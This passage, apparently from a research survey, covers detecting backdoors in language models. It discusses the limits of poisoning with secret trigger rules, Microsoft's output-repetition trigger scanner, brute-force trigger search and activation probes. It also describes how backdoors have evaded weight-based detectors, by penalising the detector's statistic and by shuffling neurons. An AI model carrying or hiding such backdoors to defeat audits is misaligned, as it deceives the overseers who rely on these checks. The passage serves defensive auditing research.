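Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more precise argument. Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 inputs according to a secret rule, and training on them produces a model that recognises new triggers. Then anyone else with 10,000 labelled inputs can run the same training and get a model that also recognises new triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own poisoning fails.

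Kaneko tested backdoors triggered by lists of 16 numbers on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Qwen2.5-7B learned the backdoor with 91% accuracy, and a defender with the same amount of labelled data recovered the rule equally well. In the hard case, the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. The attacker's accuracy was 51% and the defender's was 48%, both about chance.

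The argument shows that a defender can reconstruct the rule from labelled examples of triggered inputs. It doesn't show how to find those examples or how to tell that a model has a backdoor, which is the harder part of most audits. It also doesn't cover attacks that optimise the training inputs, such as the hidden-trigger images of Saha and colleagues. An insider at a frontier developer might also be able to edit the weights directly, and then the limits on poisoning don't apply.

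Attackers don't need cryptography to evade current detectors either. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the statistic that the weight-based detector computes. The detector's top candidate was wrong for all eight, the backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from weight comparisons by shuffling neurons, so that subtracting the base model's weights compares the wrong neurons. An auditor could probably undo a plain shuffle by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in the base model. Comparing the two models' activations instead of their weights avoided the problem but failed on backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. No method they tested resisted both kinds of evasion.

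### Methods that run the model

The strongest rivals to spectral methods look at what a model does with its inputs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's files but no base model, training data or knowledge of the hidden behaviour:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples.
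2. Find strings that recur in the output.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the rest of the prompt pays it little attention.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it may miss a variable or context-dependent trigger if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

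The tests covered models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Collecting 510 outputs from a frontier model would be affordable, but the main question is whether it would also repeat its poisoned examples. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to enthusiasm about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. That tested only the scanner's first step, with simpler sampling. The scanner's design also assumes the attacker used supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor learned through reinforcement learning may leave no fixed example for the model to repeat.

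If the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, they can also try many possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But this takes about 3.6 million runs per model, and a real auditor wouldn't know the trigger to add it to the list. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger, and instead found strings that make the model misbehave without the backdoor.

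Activation probes are better suited to a model already in use. A linear probe is a direction in a layer's representations, and an input's score is how far its representation extends along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to detect when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They built the probes from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

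A probe adds almost no computation, and it needs no base model or clean fine-tunes. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, it can't find a dormant backdoor before someone uses the trigger. Its users must also have some idea of what kind of behaviour to look for. The result comes from models with planted backdoors, and an attacker who knows the probe could train a model to avoid it.

### Use by the leading laboratories

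None of these studies reports that a leading laboratory has used a spectral method to check a frontier model for hidden behaviour before release. Microsoft's scanner relies on repeated text, attention and outputs, and Anthropic's probes rely on activations. Anthropic's study of line breaks in Claude used some Fourier analysis, but not to look for hidden behaviour. Laboratories could be running spectral checks without publishing them. Only they have the checkpoints needed to examine each stage of a closed model's training.
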